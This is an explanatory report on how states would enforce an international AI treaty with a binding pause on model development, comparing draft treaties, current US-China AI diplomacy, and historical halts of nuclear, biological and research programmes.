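# Who enforces an AI treaty: the duties of states and a binding pause on model development

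## What an AI treaty would ask of states, and where matters stand

A binding pause on AI development would be a rule of international law requiring governments to stop companies, laboratories and their own agencies from building certain AI models until agreed conditions were met. No treaty in force contains such a rule, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several since 2023. Their drafts leave much of the enforcement to member states, because an international body has no police force and can act against a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia only through the government there.

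*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty under which member states would "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions, including pausing model development where required". That sentence comes last in the list of provisions, under the heading of verification, and the paper does not expand on it. Most of the paper reviews other people's proposals, and the recommended treaty takes up a few pages at the end.

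A treaty legally binds the states that join it, which are called states parties. A state becomes a state party once it has consented to be bound, usually by ratifying a text that its government signed earlier, and the treaty is in force for it. A state that stays out is a non-party and has no duties under the treaty. Governments also make many non-binding agreements, such as declarations and codes of conduct, which lawyers call soft law. A government that ignores one of these may face political consequences, but it has not broken a legal duty.

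Developers make a model by running a very large computation, called a training run, that sets its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Later runs that adjust a finished model are also called training runs. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which special rules apply. The European Union's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

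### The conditional treaty, step by step

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose starts with a compute threshold. States would agree on the threshold, and any development above it would need oversight. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, which can bring greater risk, so the size of a run is a rough guide to which projects deserve a closer look. Computation also leaves physical traces, because it requires chips that only a few firms can make. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The researchers name no figure of their own and would let the AI safety institutes set the threshold, revise it and decide how to count compute towards it.

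The institutes or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold during development, at intervals the institutes approve. Testers would have more access than ordinary users. At the fullest level, they could examine the model's parameters directly and retrain it to see what it can be made to do. The institutes could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

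If the institutes determine that a model poses unacceptable risk, whether through loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use, states parties "should ensure its development is paused". This pause is conditional, since it applies only after the institutes make a finding about a particular model. A standing halt would instead forbid all development above a limit from the first day.

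Auditors would examine the developer as well as the model. A security audit would check how well the company protects its source code and model parameters against theft, because a thief could remove the safety features. A governance audit would examine the company's risk management and its safety culture, a concept from the nuclear industry that covers whether staff treat safety as the overriding priority. Scholefield and colleagues would let accredited private firms carry out both audits, as happens in other hazardous industries.

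Two further provisions deal with finding the projects. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would have to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do, and report how much computation each customer uses, "to the best of their ability". States would also monitor the AI chip supply chain through customs and financial records, sales reports, remote sensing of data centres and on-site inspections. The authors think an international institution might be better at inspecting, since states would suspect each other less.

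All this would ideally apply to public and private projects, including military ones. According to the proposal, the treaty cannot be effective without the United States and China. The proposal also rejects an exemption, found in several others, that would let an international laboratory build AI systems prohibited to everyone else.

### What the sentence leaves undecided

Suppose an institute finds a model too dangerous and the company secretly keeps developing it on rented machines abroad. The company's home state has broken the treaty if "ultimate responsibility" means a guarantee that development stops. But if it means due diligence, a duty to take all the measures that can reasonably be expected, then a state that passed a law, inspected the company and was deceived may have complied. The phrase has no fixed meaning in international law, and Scholefield and colleagues do not choose between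 the two readings.

It is also unclear who would order a pause. The paper's abstract describes an international network of AI safety institutes "with authority to pause development", but in its list of provisions the institutes only make the finding and states carry out the pause. An institute with authority to pause development can bind a reluctant government, whereas one that only makes findings depends on the government to act on them. The difficulty grows when the model belongs to another country. Scholefield and colleagues report a view among researchers that institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models built in their own jurisdiction, so each would have to accept the others' results. Whether a government had to halt a flagship project could then depend on its own institute's findings, which other countries would have to trust.

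The trigger also has a gap. The paper says that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, and that development stops if they determine that it does. It does not say what happens if the testers are not convinced either way, which may well be the most common case.

"Model development" could mean only the current training run, or it could also cover later adjustment of the same model, the company's internal use of it, or work on a successor that draws on the same research. A state that ordered a halt only to the training run could say it had complied. Scholefield and colleagues also set no conditions for ending a pause, which a government would want to know when defending the order to a company, and perhaps to a court.

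The proposal contains no procedure for dealing with a state that joins the treaty and then ignores violations. It provides for no vote, suspension of benefits or tribunal, so the state would keep its seat and its chips. The proposal does discuss incentives, and describes trade advantages and a share in the benefits of AI as the most promising, but it presents them mainly as reasons to join rather than to comply afterwards.

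### The drafts in order

Scholefield and colleagues' draft treaty is less strict than most earlier ones. By their account, Tolga Bilge's 2023 Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would create an international commission and sort AI development into tiers, with only a joint international laboratory allowed to build models above one limit and nobody allowed to build them above a higher one.

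Later in 2023, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* took some principles from Bilge's text and others from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. It proposes a standing halt, under which each state party "undertakes to prohibit" the development, possession and use of AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", by both civilians and soldiers, and to regulate systems between that limit and a lower "Danger Threshold". Its demands on governments are more concrete than the sentence of 2025. States would have to prepare plans for an emergency halt and test them regularly, showing that they could stop a training run before or immediately after it crossed the limit. They would also report the size and location of their large stocks of advanced chips. Suspected development of highly dangerous systems would be referred to the UN Security Council.

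Miotti and Wasil, however, are nearly as brief about what happens when a state fails to comply. Their treaty would have states take "appropriate measures" to ensure enforcement and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. States would also promise to negotiate in good faith about an international agency to verify compliance, so the treaty could well take effect before the agency exists, leaving enforcement to the states alone.

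José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, as Scholefield and colleagues report, recommend starting with a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves specific ones to later protocols. Governments took this approach to climate change in the 1990s. Villalobos and Maas favor it for AI because states can then commit themselves at the pace that politics and technical knowledge allow. They also warn that such a convention could stay too broad, and advise listing the protocols in advance with a timetable for each. A power to pause AI development would presumably have to wait for one of these protocols.

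The conditional treaty of March 2025 falls between these positions. It is binding from the start but halts only what testers reject. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that has long warned about superhuman AI, returned to the standing halt in a draft agreement that would set up its own international bodies to administer it.

### Where governments stand

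No government has adopted any of these drafts. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes national defence and does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with the rights and institutions that the convention protects. Training a new model is ordinarily research and development of this kind, so a state party could comply fully with the convention without ever having to stop a training run.

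In the United States the main instrument is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Because the accord is between one government and a group of companies, it creates no duties between states, and a company can leave it without breaking the law. Six days before the signing, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of the technology. The briefing created no obligations, but it put the subject before the only UN body that can impose binding measures on states.

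The talks between the United States and China matter more for a treaty, since both countries would have to join it. Their officials met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. The current talks began in September 2026, during trade consultations that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails at the time. When Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, the two governments formalized the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American version calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"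 and the Chinese version calls them an "AI Dialogue". Both passages mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but not limits on development.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, gave more detail about the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would help prepare for a treaty in which each country has to trust the other's test results. The warning channel resembles the hotline in Miotti and Wasil's draft. The exchange and the channel are among the easiest parts of a treaty for a government to accept, because neither obliges it to stop anything.

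Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the military understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military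 AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if both sides keep to it, the understanding concerns the use of AI in war and would not restrict training runs.

Trump told the APEC leaders that week that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The next day he announced that he and Xi would set up "some joint guardrails, the two of us", though KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. The two statements are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept a bargain between the two leading powers. That is a guess, and he has changed his emphasis more than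 once.

China says it prefers a wider forum. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that his country supported the central role of the UN in governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Xi has paired this with support for open-source AI and help for developing countries. No Chinese official proposed halting development in any of these statements, so Beijing's support for global governance is poor evidence that it would accept a pause.

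The two governments scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Yet in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. A treaty would have both countries jointly monitor these same chips and data centres.

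### Why some want a binding pause and others reject one

Supporters of a binding pause argue from competition. Miotti and Wasil say that AI companies know their systems could be highly dangerous but cannot stop, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. States face the same problem, and Scholefield and colleagues add that the harm would spread beyond the country that caused it. On this argument, a voluntary promise fails when it is most needed, and only a duty that binds every serious competitor at once lets any of them slow down without losing ground. Some of the competitors have begun to say similar things. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, Amodei called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic, which he heads, committed itself to the evaluators without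 waiting for the rest. A few legislators go further. In November, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a vastly superior intelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, then urged Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, VOA reported. Competition is a strong reason why restraint would have to be collective, but it doesn't show how likely disaster is, and experts disagree about that.

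Opponents of a pause also cite the competition between states. Trump told the APEC leaders that he did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology", and Bessent holds that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models already in use for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, a pause would give up both the lead and the protection it provides, and any cheating by the other side would make the loss worse. Several researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues review do not dispute the aim, but consider a treaty infeasible in the near future because the powers are rivals and negotiation and ratification are slow. They would rather strengthen existing standards, summits and voluntary codes. Tests also provide limited evidence of how dangerous a model is. Britain's own institute has said that its tests cannot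 certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti points out that a model which shows a worrying ability in a test is not necessarily dangerous in practice. For example, a model that answers questions about biology may still not help an amateur build a weapon. A government asked to shut down its most valuable project on such evidence would have reason to hesitate. Scholefield and colleagues accept that their treaty may have to wait until the public and policymakers see the risk differently, and that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm.

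## How states have halted weapons programmes

Some governments have stopped weapons programmes on their own, some by agreement with a rival, and Iraq because it had lost a war. These cases are useful for an AI treaty because they show what states did after promising to stop, including when nobody could check.

### Nuclear testing: the moratorium of 1958 and what followed

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout alarmed the public, especially after an American test in 1954 contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and called on the other two countries to do the same. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built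 the American warheads, wanted to keep testing, but President Dwight Eisenhower and the State Department saw that a halt would improve the country's image.

Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that a ban on nuclear tests could be monitored. Eisenhower welcomed their finding in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). The same day, he offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union did not test. Britain joined in. The moratorium therefore rested on announcements by three leaders rather than a treaty.

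The voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing stopped only the explosions. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower said the United States would continue "its active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation". Each government owned its laboratories and test sites, so it needed only to give an order to enforce the halt on them.

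Each side also had to check for tests itself, using air samples and seismographs, because the negotiators never agreed on inspection. The Geneva experts had proposed 170 control posts to detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left open who would staff the posts and who could send inspectors to a suspicious site. The Americans wanted foreign inspectors on site. The Soviets at first wanted a veto over each visit, and Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

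Negotiations opened on 31 October 1958. A week later, Eisenhower disclosed in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. He said this freed the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but he continued the suspension, and the Soviet tests then stopped. In 1959, according to Time magazine, he extended the American promise by two months over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. It lapsed on 31 December. For the next twenty months the United States was committed only to announcing any test in advance, but neither side tested. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

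The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, after a halt of almost three years. An American official estimated soon afterwards that Soviet design work had gone on vigorously since 1958 and that preparations for the tests had probably begun in the spring of 1961, according to a meeting record in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. Memoranda listed in the U.S. State Department's *August 1961* show that the United States had also been preparing. In the first days of August, President John F. Kennedy approved raising laboratory experiments to one ton, and the White House asked for a standby plan to resume testing. American underground tests began two weeks after the Soviet ones. Because the halt had covered only the final, visible step, both sides were able to make up for lost time, and they tested more than 200 weapons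 in 1961 and 1962.

The dispute over inspection also shaped the 1963 test ban treaty. American negotiators had usually asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. Rather than settle the number, the American, British and Soviet governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from outside each other's territory, and left underground testing legal. Burr and Montford consider the treaty a success for public health, but one that also made underground tests routine and so furthered the arms race. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere for years.

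The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Even so, countries have carried out fewer than a dozen tests since 1996, six of them North Korean, compared with more than 2,000 before, partly because tests are hard to hide. In *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026), Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that prepares for the treaty, describes a network of over 300 stations and laboratories that can detect an explosion of 500 tons of TNT, about 3 percent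 of the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

Evidence is lacking on tests below that size, and the moratorium is under strain there. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test in June 2020. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data as inconclusive, and the short-notice inspections that might settle the matter are unavailable until the treaty takes effect. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has said he told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis", while Russia says it will resume only if Washington does so first. In September NNSA (2026), the American nuclear weapons agency, announced that it had set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to improve the detection of small tests. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir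 Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Biological weapons: one side stopped

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme by his own decision. On 25 November 1969 he renounced the weapons and confined research to defence, such as vaccines, and in February 1970 he extended the ban to toxins. The United States gave up little, because germs act slowly and unpredictably on a battlefield and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also feared that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mainly help poorer states.

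When the United States renounced biological and toxin weapons, the president ordered an end to their development, production and stockpiling. The armed forces destroyed the stocks themselves between 1971 and 1973, including about 220 pounds of dried anthrax, without international inspectors. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that Central Intelligence Agency staff had defied the order by keeping some 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. The government had fully intended to stop but had failed to make one of its own agencies comply. With that exception, the renunciation has held for more than half a century, as far as the public record shows.

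The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, with the Soviet Union among its founders. Its parties may not develop, make or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. It has no inspectorate and leaves each government to enforce it within its own territory. A state that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

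The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme as the Biological Weapons Convention was being established. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation for making medicines, as cover for a military effort that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected the truth but had no way to inspect the plant. Proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, and from President Boris Yeltsin, who acknowledged the programme in 1992 and ordered its end. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the dead had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Russia agreed to let British and American experts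 visit its sites, but the visits tailed off within a few years without reaching the main military laboratories.

Ken Alibek, a veteran of the Soviet biological weapons programme, later said his superiors had told him that the Americans were cheating too. The lack of inspections hid the Soviet violation and left the United States unable to prove its own compliance. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons laboratory from a legitimate one.

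### South Africa: inspection after the fact

South Africa had secretly built six nuclear devices by 1989 and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president that September, decided to give them up and signed the order on 26 February 1990. The threat that had justified the bombs was receding as Cuban troops left Angola and the Cold War ended, and keeping the bombs made it harder to end the country's isolation. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave them to its successor.

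The order covered South Africa's whole nuclear weapons programme. The country shut the enrichment plant that had made its weapons-grade uranium, took the devices apart, melted down the uranium parts and shredded the design documents. The state arms company Armscor and the national nuclear corporation did the work while an auditor appointed by de Klerk observed. They finished by early July 1991, and on 10 July South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection.

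The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, sent its first team to South Africa in November 1991 to verify the country's nuclear material. South Africa had not told the agency about its bombs, which President de Klerk disclosed to parliament on 24 March 1993. The agency then brought in weapons specialists, who interviewed staff, examined the former weapons buildings and watched workers make two test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable. They also used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to calculate how much uranium it should have produced, and compared the result with what South Africa had declared. In September 1993 the agency reported that it had found no sign of missing material or surviving weapon components. The halt has held for more than 35 years, although the inspectors could not reconstruct everything about the programme because the designs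 were gone.

South Africa's disarmament is the most complete success of the four, and the conditions were unusually favourable. The programme was small, the government no longer wanted it, and the country benefited from convincing others that it had disarmed. South Africa also opened its records to inspectors, which made their work much easier.

### Iraq: a halt imposed by the victors

Iraq did not want to give up its weapons programmes. On 3 April 1991, weeks after an American-led coalition had driven the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687. The resolution required Iraq to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and to give up nuclear weapons and the material and research facilities for making them.

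In Iraq, outsiders enforced and verified the halt. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled missiles and chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Their inspectors could go to undeclared sites, and an embargo on Iraqi oil would last until the Security Council was satisfied that Iraq had disarmed. By its own count, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, more than 38,000 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals used to make them.

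The inspectors also found what Iraq had hidden. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team that was photographing lorries loaded with uranium enrichment equipment. That September guards held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they would not hand back documents about bomb design. Iraq denied having made any biological weapons until July 1995, when UNSCOM confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals needed. It admitted much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. In 1996 UNSCOM demolished the main production site, Al Hakam, which Iraq had presented as an animal feed factory.

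Cooperation between Iraq and UNSCOM broke down for reasons on both sides. Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 and could not document this, so inspectors could never account for them all. It blocked visits to presidential sites and accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, and American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop. The United States had also indicated that sanctions would probably stay as long as Saddam ruled, which left him little to gain by complying. Iraq ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October 1998. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British aircraft attacked.

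Inspectors from a successor commission returned in November 2002 and withdrew in March 2003, just before the American-led invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the occupiers' own search team, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. The halt had largely worked, but the inspectors could not prove it to governments that expected deceit.

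### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty fail?

Before 1991, Iraq pursued the bomb while it was a party to the NPT and the IAEA was regularly inspecting the sites Iraq chose to declare. This is stronger evidence against the treaty than the number of countries that have acquired the bomb since it was ratified, which critics usually cite. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Free Beacon, says there were five recognised nuclear powers at ratification and that four more countries have since acquired the bomb, and it uses this record to argue against a similar treaty for AI.

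Four countries have nuclear weapons besides the five recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The first three never joined the treaty, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal, probably had a usable device before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Only North Korea joined, cheated and then announced that it was leaving. These cases show that the treaty did not restrain determined countries outside it, but they are weaker evidence of its effect on the roughly 190 countries that joined.

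Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty compare the number of countries with nuclear weapons, now nine, with President Kennedy's warning in March 1963 that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. That warning is a poor baseline for measuring the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was trying to win support for a test ban.

The Free Beacon offers another explanation, that most American allies did not build the bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them. This is probably right about West Germany, Japan and South Korea, and the article cites current South Korean public support for a national arsenal as a sign of what happens when that trust weakens. It explains Sweden less well, since Sweden belonged to no alliance and had done serious research on a bomb, yet gave up the idea in the 1960s and joined the NPT. The NPT and the American guarantees also worked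 together, because an ally that renounced the bomb wanted assurance that its neighbours had done the same.

The NPT probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, with a great deal of help from American power. Its members still disagree about the bargain, and Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes that their review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. The treaty is also an imperfect model for an AI pause because it let the five leading powers keep their weapons and asked other states not to acquire them, whereas a pause on the most advanced AI would restrict those in the lead first.

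### The cases side by side, and AI

| Halt | Who decided | What had to stop | Who enforced it | Who checked | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | Three leaders, separately | Test explosions only | Each government | Each rival, from outside | Almost 3 years | Soviet tests, September 1961 |
| US biological weapons, 1969 | President Nixon | All but defensive research | US armed forces and agencies | No outside body | Since 1969, apart from the CIA's toxin | Still in force |
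| Soviet biological weapons, 1972 convention | Soviet government, by treaty | All but peaceful work | Soviet government | Nobody | Never observed | Exposed by defectors, admitted in 1992 |
| South African bomb, 1990 | President de Klerk | Whole programme | State companies | IAEA, afterwards | Since 1990 | Still in force |
| Iraq, Resolution 687 | Security Council | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles | UN inspectors, sanctions, threat of force | UNSCOM and IAEA | Inspections lasted over 7 years | Iraq ended cooperation, and inspectors left in 1998 |

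The comparison with AI is strongest on the rivalry between states. Laboratories and generals warned Eisenhower and Kennedy that the other side would use a halt to catch up, and any president who paused AI would hear the same. Advanced AI also needs scarce equipment, as the bomb did. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would have states locate the chips and monitor their use. Soviet designers came out of the 1958 moratorium with better methods and a queue of projects, and AI developers could do the same if a pause stops only large training runs while research continues.

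The plainest difference between these programmes and AI development is ownership. Every programme in the table belonged to a state, so a president could close it by ordering his own employees to stop. Companies build most advanced AI, so a government would need legal powers over private property to halt their work, and the companies could oppose it in court and in the legislature.

A pause on AI development would require states to give up more than Nixon did when he ended the US biological weapons programme. Those weapons had no commercial market and his generals could do without them, whereas AI earns money and has a great many users. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, likens the risks of AI to those of nuclear and biological weapons, but the cost of restricting it to that of environmental rules, which make countries forgo economic gains. He expects businesses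 with a stake in AI to put substantial effort into getting the limits lifted, whether or not the danger has passed.

Biological weapons offer the closest parallel on dual use, where the same equipment and knowledge serve peaceful and dangerous ends. The Soviet Biopreparat programme was presented as medical work, and Iraq's Al Hakam plant as an animal feed factory. A data centre that serves customers with an existing model can also train a new one, so Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips to check how they are being used. Better algorithms pose a harder problem, since they reduce the number of chips a developer needs and people can memorise them and take them elsewhere.

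Time may be the greatest obstacle. The IAEA took nearly two years to reach its conclusions about South Africa, even though South Africa was cooperating, and Iraq hid its biological weapons from far more intrusive inspectors for four years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. Finke reports that the fastest construction so far of a data centre for the most advanced models took around four months. Inspectors working at the pace of the 1990s could still be examining records when a cheating state finished its model.

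## How researchers, funders and AI companies have paused dangerous work

Scientists and companies have also stopped dangerous work without a treaty, and sometimes without any law requiring it. Whoever asked for the pause usually had some leverage over the people who had to stop, such as a grant, a professional reputation or an employment contract. The pauses tended to fail where there was no such leverage.

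### Recombinant DNA: a pause among colleagues

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape, and he put the experiment off.

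In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal Science asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for caution in work with other animal DNA.

None of the signatories could order anyone to stop. But the field was small and some of its leaders had signed, so a biologist who ignored them risked losing the respect of the people who would review his next paper or grant application. No laboratory is known to have broken the pause.

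About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to restart the paused research. They agreed that most of it could resume with safeguards matched to the risk, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Experiments with the most dangerous organisms would remain off limits. Some participants, including James Watson, who had signed the letter, wanted no restrictions. The lawyers warned that an accident could bring ruinous lawsuits, which seems to have helped bring about the agreement.

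In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines for the scientists it paid, and it could then punish those who broke them. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval, NIH withdrew some of his grants. Funding rules were less effective when scientists were racing each other. In 1977 a San Francisco team competing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, and NIH did not punish them.

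The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Congress considered several bills to close this gap in 1977 but passed none. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. In July 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The next year, it replaced the moratorium with a local law that also covered private laboratories.

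### Dangerous pathogens: the power of the funder

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. After an outcry, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced in January 2012 that they would stop such experiments for 60 days. They kept studying viruses found in nature.

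The pause lasted a year. The researchers who had declared it ended it in January 2013, but they told colleagues who worked in the United States or had American funding to wait until the US government had set its conditions. NIH had paid for both original studies, so its opinion mattered even to the researchers in Rotterdam.

The American government used that power more openly in October 2014, after accidents at its own laboratories, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax. It stopped new funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) It also asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. An agency head could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health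 or national security.

The funding pause at first applied to 21 projects, according to the journal Nature. NIH later let ten of them go ahead. The other eleven, eight on flu and three on MERS, stayed on hold until December 2017, when the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such proposals one at a time.

One grant shows how much depended on the definition of the paused research. In 2016 NIH staff questioned whether the pause covered work by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners in Wuhan, who were combining parts of bat coronaviruses. NIH decided that it did not, on condition that the researchers stop and report if a combined virus grew much better than its parent. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth denied. NIH has also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind the COVID-19 pandemic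 to have become it. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The penalty was severe but came years after the experiments, and NIH had relied on EcoHealth to report against its own interest.

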